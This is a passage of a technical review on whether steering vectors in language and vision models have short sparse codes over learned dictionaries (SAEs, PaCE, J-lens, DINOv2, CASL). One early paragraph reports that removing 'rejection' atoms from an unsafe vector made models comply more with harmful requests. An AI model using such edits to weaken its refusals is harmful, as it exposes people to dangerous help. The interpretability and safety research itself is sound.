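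In the one setting for which Hiramatsu and colleagues show the full comparison, adding a surviving atom also changed different answers in similar ways, and these changes differed between atoms. They differed partly because the filter removes atoms that duplicate others. The filter also discards atoms for tone or style as irrelevant, although someone dissecting an editing vector may want to find such side effects. Only two atoms survived for the biomedical vector at Llama's earlier layer, although its reconstruction used at least nine. Rebuilding the vector from the surviving atoms alone would show how much of it the named concepts explain.

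The most direct evidence that individual atoms matter comes from removing one. The unsafe vector contained atoms that judges labelled as rejection, such as describing a request as illegal. Removing the vector's component along such an atom made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The change was clear at the earlier layer of both models, but slight or undetectable at the later ones. Adding the whole vector had usually not increased compliance, which is consistent with it containing atoms with opposite effects. Removing other atoms of similar weight would test whether the change was specific to rejection. Removing the component along an atom also removes what overlapping atoms contribute in that direction, so it is not quite the same as setting one coefficient to zero.

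Counting atoms can also overstate the number of concepts when codes must be non-negative. For example, one of the rejection atoms corresponds to leaving out the requested details, which an SSAE could represent as a negative amount of an atom for giving details.

### Shared dictionaries and new concepts

A dictionary for one contrast is not shared in the sense of the sparse expansion hypothesis. Combining the biomedical and safety dictionaries for the same layer gives 32 atoms that rebuild both vectors, but one could do this for any two vectors. If the dictionary were shared, each new contrast would need fewer new atoms because the dictionary would already contain most of its parts. One could test this by expanding each contrast's editing vector over dictionaries learned from the other contrasts.

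An SSAE could learn a joint dictionary from pairs that vary in many concepts, but its theorem covers at most d of them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that one can pair any two texts from a dataset. If the texts are diverse, V would include most of the concepts in the data, and Joshi and colleagues expect a model to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions could not all be linearly independent, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem is better suited to narrower data, where one can control what varies. For example, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trains SSAEs and other SAEs on grammar-generated sentences whose concepts are known.

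Neither method's atoms have been shown to express concepts absent from training. The French atom carried over to new words, but French was already in the dictionary. A concept that stays the same within every training pair cancels from every difference, so the differences contain no information about its direction. If the SSAE's assumptions also held for a larger set of concepts that included a new one, the new concept's direction would be linearly independent of all the learned atoms, and no combination of them could reproduce it exactly. In the SSAE's model every concept has its own atom, so k is 1 for each concept in the dictionary and a new concept needs a new atom. Short codes for unseen concepts would require concepts to share parts, which the theorem does not cover.

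## Sparse coding of language model activations

A dictionary that represents a network's activations sparsely is a reasonable one to try for editing vectors too. But most editing vectors are differences between averaged activations, so findings about activations bear on the sparse expansion hypothesis only if they also hold for those differences.

### From word vectors to SAEs

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote each word embedding as a linear combination of roughly five atoms from a shared set of about 2,000. For a word with several meanings, different atoms captured different meanings.

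In one respect this is closer to the sparse expansion hypothesis than most later work on activations, because a word's embedding summarises all the contexts in which the word occurs, much as a difference of means summarises many texts. The words also far outnumbered the atoms, so the dictionary could not hold a copy of each embedding. But nobody adds these vectors to a network to change its behaviour, so the result supports only a geometric claim about word embeddings rather than concept directions.

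In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) used SAEs to extend sparse coding to language model activations. An activation depends on all the preceding text, so there is no fixed list of vectors to expand. Dictionaries soon grew to millions of atoms.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

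The SAEs that researchers have used on editing vectors typically activate 60 to 200 latents per token. In the Gemma SAE that Mayne and colleagues used, the number of active latents is about 8% of the layer's dimension, so these codes are sparse but not extremely short.

Even the largest dictionaries lose information that the network uses. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

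In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's reconstruction error vector. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

A linear error matters for editing vectors because it doesn't average out. Suppose the SAE's error on an activation x is Bx plus a random remainder, where B is a fixed matrix. With enough texts, the difference between the mean errors on the two sets of texts tends to Bv, where v is the editing vector. If Bv = 0.3v, the SAE's reconstructions will lack 30% of v however many texts one collects.

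The error may not come from the dictionary, because an L1 penalty also produces a partly linear error by shrinking coefficients. Refitting the coefficients removes the error caused by shrinkage. Expanding v directly over the atoms would show how much of Bv the dictionary lacks.

### Dictionaries of named concepts

The atoms of an SAE have no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. *PaCE* avoids this step by building its dictionary from concepts chosen in advance. It takes the 40,000 most frequent words of a standard collection of English texts and has GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. It then subtracts the activations for other concepts from those for the target concept, rescales the differences to length one, and uses their first principal component as that concept's atom.

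The experiments use the 10,000 most frequent concepts, which GPT-4 sorts in advance into harmless and undesirable ones for the task. For each prompt, *PaCE* finds a code for the activation by minimising the squared error plus a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties. It then sets the coefficients of the 50 most undesirable concepts to zero, rebuilds the activation, and adds back the residual, which may contain information the dictionary lacks, such as grammar. The resulting edit is a combination of at most 50 atoms, but it varies from prompt to prompt.

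The method made two Llama 2 models considerably safer against prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but the comparison of penalties gives little evidence that sparsity is the reason. The mixed penalty gave a safety score of 72.0%, compared with 68.9% for the squared L2 penalty alone, which produces dense codes, and 66.5% for the L1 penalty alone. With OMP, the score rose from 63.1% with 50 atoms to 70.8% with 200. Because the method adds the residual back, none of these scores measures how much of an activation the atoms explain.

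An analysis of the concept directions themselves is more relevant to the hypothesis, because each direction resembles an editing vector. *PaCE* joins a concept's directions from 19 layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 into one vector of 97,280 numbers. The 10,000 vectors could have spanned 10,000 dimensions, but 1,712 dimensions capture 95% of their total squared length. The vectors therefore share much of their structure, although a shared subspace of this size does not imply that each vector can be written with only a few dictionary entries.

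The next step, a clustering method, comes closer to testing the hypothesis. It writes each concept vector as a sparse combination of the other concept vectors, so no vector can serve as its own atom. The combinations draw mainly on vectors in the same cluster, such as the cluster for education words or the one for cities. This is partly because the method forms the clusters from those combinations. The vectors for near-synonyms such as "college" and "university" can also stand in for each other without sharing any simpler parts.

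### One direction for each word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) fix the meaning of each atom differently. Their atoms, the J-lens vectors, correspond to the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They compute these vectors for each layer as follows.

1. For one prompt, find how a small change to the activation at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. To first order, a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this.
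2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is one d × d matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of the product is the J-lens vector of one token.

The inner product of an activation with a token's vector estimates how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce that token, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the general tendency.

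There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together express any activation. The J-space contains only sparse, non-negative combinations of these vectors, usually of at most 25. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit to find the part of an activation that lies in the J-space.

The number of active atoms is estimated by comparing the J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. Counting stops when another J-lens vector would improve the fit by less than another random direction would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median count is near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 from there until shortly before the output. At that count, the J-lens vectors explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explain, so at least nine tenths of a typical activation lies outside the J-space.

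A set of 25 atoms may represent fewer than 25 concepts. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, its strongest J-lens vectors already included those for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were detectable at any one position across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer.

To see what the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of layers. They did not remove components for tokens that the model was already likely to output next. The removal barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and accuracy on questions that need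 an unstated intermediate step dropped to near zero. The procedure removes at most ten directions per position and only in some layers, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes it as deleting the J-space entirely.

### Editing vectors over the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also expanded concept directions, the kind of vector that the sparse expansion hypothesis is about. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the mean activation over 100 other concepts. They then split this difference into a J-space part, made of 16 atoms, and a remainder.

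The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 and an error of about 97%. Some of this fit would occur by chance, since in a layer with 8,192 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random atoms, one for each token in the vocabulary, would explain around 3% of a random vector. Judged by geometry, these concept vectors have no short code over this dictionary.

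The effects on the output differed greatly. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's and checked whether the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The vector for the step ("spider") was a difference of means, computed without the J-lens and then expanded over 25 atoms. The experiment tested whether swapping it for the vector of an alternative changed the answer to match.

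| | Naming an item | Unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space parts | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainders | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A short code can therefore produce most of a concept vector's effect while accounting for very little of its length. This is the clearest case so far in which the functional claim holds but the geometric one does not. The last row shows that the rest of the vector has its effect mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

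Two features of the design favour the J-space. Its atoms are by definition the directions that affect output words, so their success at changing which word the model names partly follows from that definition. The result for the unstated step is better evidence, because the model never outputs the word for that step. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled the two parts to the same length in the naming experiment, although the remainder is almost four times as long in the original vector. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution to an ordinary edit.

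The atoms may fit poorly in geometric terms because of how they are computed. A J-lens vector is the direction that raises a token's score fastest on average. Garg and colleagues would call it a probe vector rather than a representation vector. The inner product with the J-lens vector for "spider" can detect the concept well even if little of the length of the concept's representation vector lies along that direction.

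Some evidence also bears on the mechanistic claim. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but barely amplifies the output directions of individual neurons. Some amplification is expected because the vectors come from derivatives through those same blocks. A less circular test replaced one country's vector with another's in prompts about the first country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed. Across 16 such question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was weakly present in the J-space, as numbers often were.

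### Concepts without a word of their own

Dictionaries with one atom per token leave out concepts that take several tokens to name. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran the J-lens on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When a model had to infer "black hole", the J-lens produced only "black". Adding the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" would get the same vector as "hole black".

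Gong and colleagues instead have the model read the whole phrase and compute a vector from the activations that follow. To test this, they took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector for the split word was closest to the J-lens vector of the intact word in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% for the average of the two fragments' vectors. "Airport" is evidently not a combination of "air" and "port" in these models, so it needs other atoms or one of its own.

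It is still unknown whether phrases share simpler parts that are not words or each need an atom of their own. Gurnee and colleagues tried a much larger set of atoms, using a trained model to propose a short list of phrases for each activation. Combinations of the phrases' vectors explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to give all directions equal variance. This is not directly comparable with the 10% figure, but more than two thirds of the variance remained unexplained even with a free choice of phrases.

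### Latents that are active on most tokens

Some structure in activations is not sparse. Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens or more, and researchers long suspected that these were training artifacts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. An SAE trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents still learned dense ones.

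The dense latents track properties that are relevant to almost every token. Some track position in a sentence, paragraph or text, while others track whether the current word is a content word, how uncertain the model is about the next token, or which letter the next token begins with. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

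This contradicts the strict claim that every activation is a sum of rarely active parts, but a modified version is still possible. About a hundred of that layer's latents are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and most of the densest come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs such a pair to represent both directions along a single line, because its coefficients cannot be negative. The dense part therefore occupies a small share of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, and the rest can still be sparse.

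Much of this cancels in a difference of means, since position and uncertainty will usually be similar in both sets of texts. It remains in task vectors because they are plain averages.

Some pairs of dense latents in the middle layers pose a harder problem for editing vectors. They seem to mark which of the current text's topics is active, so the same direction stands for different concepts in different texts. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. A concept marked this way has no fixed direction, so averaging over many texts would cancel it, and no dictionary could recover it from the difference of means. This interpretation is tentative, because the pairs might instead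 track general properties that are hard to describe.

### Concepts on circles and curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of related SAE atoms and found circles that represent weekdays and months in several language models. They also showed that models use these circles to calculate with dates.

Points on a circle can have short codes because the circle lies in a plane, where three atoms 120 degrees apart can reproduce any point with at most two positive coefficients. But none of those atoms would represent a particular day. Circles are therefore evidence mainly against reading each latent as one concept, and much weaker evidence against sparse codes for activations.

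Some changes to an activation cannot be made by adding a fixed editing vector. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the difference of means for Tuesday is 7/6 times Tuesday's position, which needs at most two signed atoms. Adding it to Monday's activation gives a point slightly more than halfway from Monday to Tuesday in angle, but almost twice as far from the centre as either day. The editing vector is sparse, but it moves the activation off the circle, where later layers may not process it correctly.

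Adding one fixed vector cannot turn each day of the week into the next. The seven steps between days point in different directions and add up to zero, so their average is the zero vector. A rotation can make this change, but the sparse expansion hypothesis doesn't cover such an edit. Finding short codes for other editing vectors would not make the change possible with a fixed vector.

### Networks that have learned nothing

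Interpretable latents are weaker evidence if an untrained network also produces them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction measures and automatic scores of how well a description fits each latent were similar to those for trained models.

The usual reply is that random weights don't erase the structure of the input. Text consists of separate tokens, and a random network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find latents for individual words even though the network has learned no concepts. On this view, latents for more abstract properties distinguish a trained model from a random one, but average scores don't show the difference.

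The same effect could produce short codes for editing vectors. Suppose an untrained network gives every word its own activation, all of equal length and nearly perpendicular. Suppose also that the French and English texts share no words, and that each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in its language. The difference between the French and English means then involves every word in both vocabularies, but most of its squared length comes from the common words. The ten most frequent words of each language, 20 atoms in all, reconstruct this difference with an error of 24% of its length. That would look like a good result for the hypothesis, even though the network has no concept of French.

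The functional test excludes this case because no vector can make an untrained network produce French. As a further control, a geometric test could expand the difference of means for the same texts in an untrained copy of the network, using an SAE trained on that copy. The fit in the trained network would count as evidence of learned parts only if it were clearly better than the fit in the untrained copy.

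## Sparse coding of vision model activations

In 1996, Olshausen and Field fitted a dictionary to small patches of natural photographs, requiring only that a few atoms rebuild each patch. The atoms were short edges at particular positions and angles, like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trace interpretability's dictionary methods back to this result. But Olshausen and Field fitted their dictionary to pixels, so the edges describe photographs rather than anything a network learned. A vision network computes its activations from such photographs and can inherit their sparse structure without representing any concepts, much as an untrained language model inherits the separateness of words.

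### Eight atoms per patch

DINOv2 is an image model trained on unlabelled photographs. It splits an image into patches and computes a 768-dimensional activation for each. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms on these activations. The SAE used an average of eight atoms per activation and explained over 88% of the variance, whereas the best eight of 32,000 random atoms would explain less than a fifth of a random vector. The average number of atoms used was about 1% of the layer's dimension, compared with 8% for the Gemma SAE that Mayne and colleagues used.

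Editing vectors may need more atoms than this suggests. To make the dictionary reproducible, Fel, Wang and colleagues required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. Such an atom can resemble a whole patch. If one atom stands for a rabbit's ear against grass, it can reconstruct that patch by itself, but a vector that adds only the ear needs that atom minus a second atom for grass.

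The study also examined which atoms contribute to linear probes, which read a property such as depth from the activations. The 50 atoms that mattered most for dividing an image into objects were all active along outlines. The depth probe relied on atoms that respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Classification used a wider range of atoms, including some that were active everywhere except on the object and became inactive when the object was removed from the image. For each task, the 100 most relevant atoms were more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were. Each probe therefore draws on related atoms, but ranking atoms by relevance doesn't show how many are needed to reconstruct the probe.

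The dictionary also had more pairs of similar atoms than a random dictionary, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions, which doesn't fit the idea that the directions are independent and nearly perpendicular. Three latents were weakly active almost everywhere and encoded position. Within a single image, the activations formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud even without their positional components. Mixtures of about ten landmark points per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAE did. However, fitting new landmarks to each image gives every image its own dictionary, which makes a short description much easier to find.

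From these observations, Fel, Wang and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. An activation is a sum of a few mixtures, each drawn from its own group of landmarks, such as animals, colours or textures. Suppose the animal group contains only a rabbit, a dog and a cat, equally common. The difference of means for rabbits is then

v = rabbit − ½ dog − ½ cat

which takes three atoms if the landmarks are the dictionary. If each atom is instead a landmark's deviation from the group's average, v is a multiple of one atom. But adding v to a dog gives "rabbit + ½ dog − ½ cat", which is not a valid mixture because one weight is negative. Under this hypothesis an edit should also stop at the landmark, which might explain why stronger steering eventually stops helping or backfires.

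Fel, Wang and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. They point out that attention, the operation that combines information from different patches, naturally produces such sums because each attention head outputs a weighted average with positive weights. But this is also true of an untrained network, so it shows that the geometry is possible, not that the landmarks are concepts. They also prove that the activations alone don't determine a unique set of groups.

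### Concepts that need a subspace

Some visual properties, such as the direction of light, vary continuously in several ways. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues therefore replace single atoms with blocks, each a small group of atoms that spans a subspace. They count active blocks instead of active atoms:

‖c‖₂,₀ = number of blocks with at least one non-zero coefficient

Their derivation assumes that each block is usually off, and that when it is on, its coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere within a ball. If the noise is Gaussian, the most probable code minimises

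½‖x − Dc‖₂² + λ‖c‖₂,₀

Each active block adds a penalty of λ, regardless of where the activation lies within it. Rotating the atoms within a block changes neither term of the objective, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

In a synthetic test with known circles, spheres and other shapes, three versions of this method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape from its best-matching block, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. A large gap was likely, because the data fit the assumptions of the block model and no single direction can trace a circle. The results on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are more informative. Blocks described its activations more compactly than single directions did, counting both the code and the remaining error. The concepts found with blocks typically had two to four dimensions.

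An editing vector inside a three-dimensional block needs at most three atoms, so this evidence is compatible with a small k, but k then depends on how the dictionary covers the subspace. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a well-known set of neurons that each detect curves at one orientation. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that these neurons all read from a single continuous curve manifold. If the curve directions lay in a plane, a block of two atoms could express each of them exactly with k = 2. The sixteen evenly spaced atoms of the earlier example would reduce k to 1. The larger dictionary gives sparser codes, but it doesn't show that all its atoms belong to one concept.

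### Concepts at several levels

Concepts can also be nested, as "poodle" is within "dog". *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests whether SAEs recover such a hierarchy when directions at different levels are perpendicular but those at the same level may overlap. The synthetic data had 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. SAEs with ReLU and BatchTopK pulled the children's atoms towards their parents, which is the absorption described earlier. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves, kept the levels separate but made siblings point away from each other. An SAE that chooses its atoms by matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap within them, unless the siblings were too similar. It subtracts the dog atom's contribution before choosing again, so the next atom only has to represent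 what distinguishes poodles from other dogs.

On the activations of four vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. This is weak evidence that the concepts are nested, because a better search should improve reconstruction even if they aren't, and a wrong dictionary can also improve it. The order in which the encoder chooses atoms is more suggestive. On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the first atoms chosen tended to resemble whole digits and later ones added pen strokes. But that experiment, like Olshausen and Field's, used pixels, so it is evidence about images rather than a network.

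If the concepts are nested, the number of atoms, k, in an editing vector for "poodle" depends on the comparison set. Turning another dog into a poodle takes one atom, while adding a poodle where there was no dog takes one atom for each level of the hierarchy.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also trained SAEs on CLIP's embeddings of photographs and their captions. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that responded to only one of the two, whereas the matching-pursuit SAE learned many that responded to both. The paper suggests that the atoms selected first account for what marks an input as a picture or a text, leaving a remainder in which the two are more alike. If pictures and captions had separate atoms, the picture and caption editing vectors for "dog" would each use one atom and have none in common. Short codes alone therefore don't show that two vectors share parts, and testing this also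 requires comparing their supports.

### One concept split over many patches

An SAE can also use too many atoms for a concept because it encodes each patch separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, this amounts to assuming that the atoms active in neighbouring patches are independent. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss provides no spatial incentive to use one atom for a whole lawn rather than several that cover scattered parts of it. In DINOv2, however, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same image do.

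The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch a code in two parts. One encoder estimates the first part from the neighbouring patches alone, and a second encoder accounts for what the first part fails to reconstruct. The training loss encourages neighbours to have similar first parts and different second parts.

The DINOv2 experiments used photographs with every region labelled by hand. The measure for each labelled class was the F1 score of the best single latent, which penalises both misses and false alarms, divided by the F1 score of a linear probe. With TopK, this ratio rose from 57.5% for the standard SAE to 65.4% for Spatial-SAE. Reconstruction got worse, as explained variance fell by 0.11 for broad patterns and 0.37 for the finest detail. Much of the fine detail would cancel in a difference of means over whole objects, so an editing vector computed this way might lose less than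 an activation does.

Whether fragmentation increases k depends on how much the fragments' directions differ. Suppose five atoms are active only on grass patches, and each covers a fifth of them with equal strength. The grass vector then contains all five equally. If the atoms are perpendicular, the best single atom leaves an error of 89%. If every pair has a cosine of 0.9, one atom leaves only 28%. Maps of where each latent is active show gaps in its coverage of a concept, but they cannot distinguish these two cases because they do not show the angles between atoms.

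Changing the training objective reduces the splitting, so the objective is evidently part of the cause. But even the improved latents reach only about two thirds of the linear probe's score. Either concepts with several dimensions or a dictionary that is still wrong would produce such a gap.

### Changing an image through a few latents

Detection scores don't directly measure editing vectors, because the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that writes it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both directions for vision networks. If z is the detector's output for an activation x, they build on an earlier estimate of the writing direction:

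s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

If z is simply 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, this formula gives the difference of means.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, apply sparse codes to image editing in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They observe that pushing harder along a learned "smile" direction also changes a person's identity, hair and gender, and suspect that the direction mixes several components. They state the sparse expansion hypothesis explicitly, but require the L0 norm to be small relative to the number of atoms instead of the dimension d. If the 65,536 atoms of their main SAE span its 512-dimensional space, any vector in that space meets this weaker condition, because it can be written with at most 512 atoms.

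Their method has three steps.

1. Train an SAE with an L1 penalty on activations from the middle of the diffusion model, treating each location in the image as a separate activation with code z.
2. For each concept, learn a matrix W and a bias b so that adding Wz + b to the activation moves the image towards a text description of the concept. A penalty on changed pixels keeps the rest of the image similar.
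3. Keep the k latents with the largest weights in W, multiply their activations by a chosen strength, and add only their contribution to the activation.

He and colleagues tested k = 1 on 32 face images per attribute. They measured precision as the change in the target attribute's classifier score divided by the average change in the other attributes' scores. Separately, they trained classifiers to detect each attribute using 1 to 16 selected latents, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

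| Attribute | Precision, one latent | Precision, best other method | Detection, 1 latent | Detection, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67% | 99% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 68% | 82% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 66% | 86% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 76% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 68% | 94% |

Using a single latent gave the highest precision for every attribute, but there were so few images that sampling error could readily explain every lead except the one for smiling. Adding more latents steadily reduced precision for smiling. He and colleagues conclude that sparse edits are the most precise. They also claim accuracy above 93% for all concepts with 16 latents, but their figures for big noses and youth contradict this.

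The edit with k = 1 adds a column of W, multiplied by the latent's current activation, rather than an atom of the SAE's dictionary. The column is trained to produce that particular concept. It determines what the edit does, while the latent determines where and how strongly the edit acts, so a latent that detects smiles only 67% of the time can still control a precise smile edit. Since He and colleagues learn a new W for each concept, the columns don't form a shared dictionary, and nothing in the second step penalises the number of latents used. The experiment shows that one gated direction can be enough for an edit. They could test the hypothesis as they state it by computing a difference of means for smiling and expanding it over the SAE's own atoms.

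Their measure of sparsity, the share of latents whose average activation exceeds a small threshold, has a similar problem. The share fell from 6.3% to 0.4% as the dictionary grew from 8,192 to 262,144 atoms, but only because the dictionary grew faster than the number of such latents, which rose from about 520 to 1,020.

### Removing and swapping concepts in CLIP

In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) edit CLIP's image embeddings directly. They use canonical correlation analysis to find directions along which image and text embeddings vary together, and match these one to one with object classes. They then use the lasso to compute a sparse code for each image over the resulting atoms. They remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, and swap two concepts by moving the coefficient from one atom to the other.

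On 500 classes of photographs, removing a class's atom lowered a classifier's probability for that class by 0.87 on average, and swapping it for another class's atom raised the new class's probability by 0.95. With *SpLiCE*, which expands CLIP embeddings over words, the changes were 0.20 and 0.36. These edits are sparse by construction, because a swap adds a multiple of one atom and subtracts the same multiple of another. Their success shows that the atoms work well for editing embeddings that a classifier reads, but not that vectors obtained in other ways would also have short codes.

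The image codes were not very sparse. Classification by comparison with text was most accurate when about half of the coefficients were zero. The ten largest coefficients accounted for 30% of the total squared size, compared with 89% for *SpLiCE*. But *SpLiCE*'s reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.58 with the original embeddings, while those of Gordon and colleagues reached 0.99. The better editing method had denser codes, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the two methods also use different atoms. Gordon and colleagues match their atoms to the classes that the test tries to change, whereas removing one word from a *SpLiCE* code may leave related words in place.

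### How the language results compare

In both vision and language models, a few directions can change a concept without reconstructing its difference of means. The single smile latent resembles the anger atom in GPT-2 XL, which worked better than the vector it came from. The vision results also have the same weaknesses as the language results. He et al. train directions for their effect, as Kharlapenko et al. did with task vectors, while Gordon et al. choose atoms for named concepts in advance, as *PaCE* does.

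The vision and language dictionaries also have some properties in common. DINOv2's weak positional latents resemble the dense latents in Gemma, and both models have atoms that point in opposite directions. Multi-dimensional concepts appear in both vision and language models, but the language examples are mostly special cases such as weekdays and months, whereas two to four dimensions were typical in DINOv3. The data may explain part of this difference, since light, pose and curvature vary continuously while text consists of separate words. The method may explain the rest, since *Structuring Sparsity* looked for subspaces and most language studies looked for single directions.

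The small number of atoms per activation in DINOv2 is also hard to compare with the language results. Patches of sky or grass vary little, so atoms built from real activations can reconstruct the activations of such patches almost completely. Explained variance is also a more lenient measure than a language model's prediction loss, because a small reconstruction error can remove information that the network needs. An untrained copy of the vision model would be a useful control, since Olshausen and Field obtained sparse codes from pixels alone.
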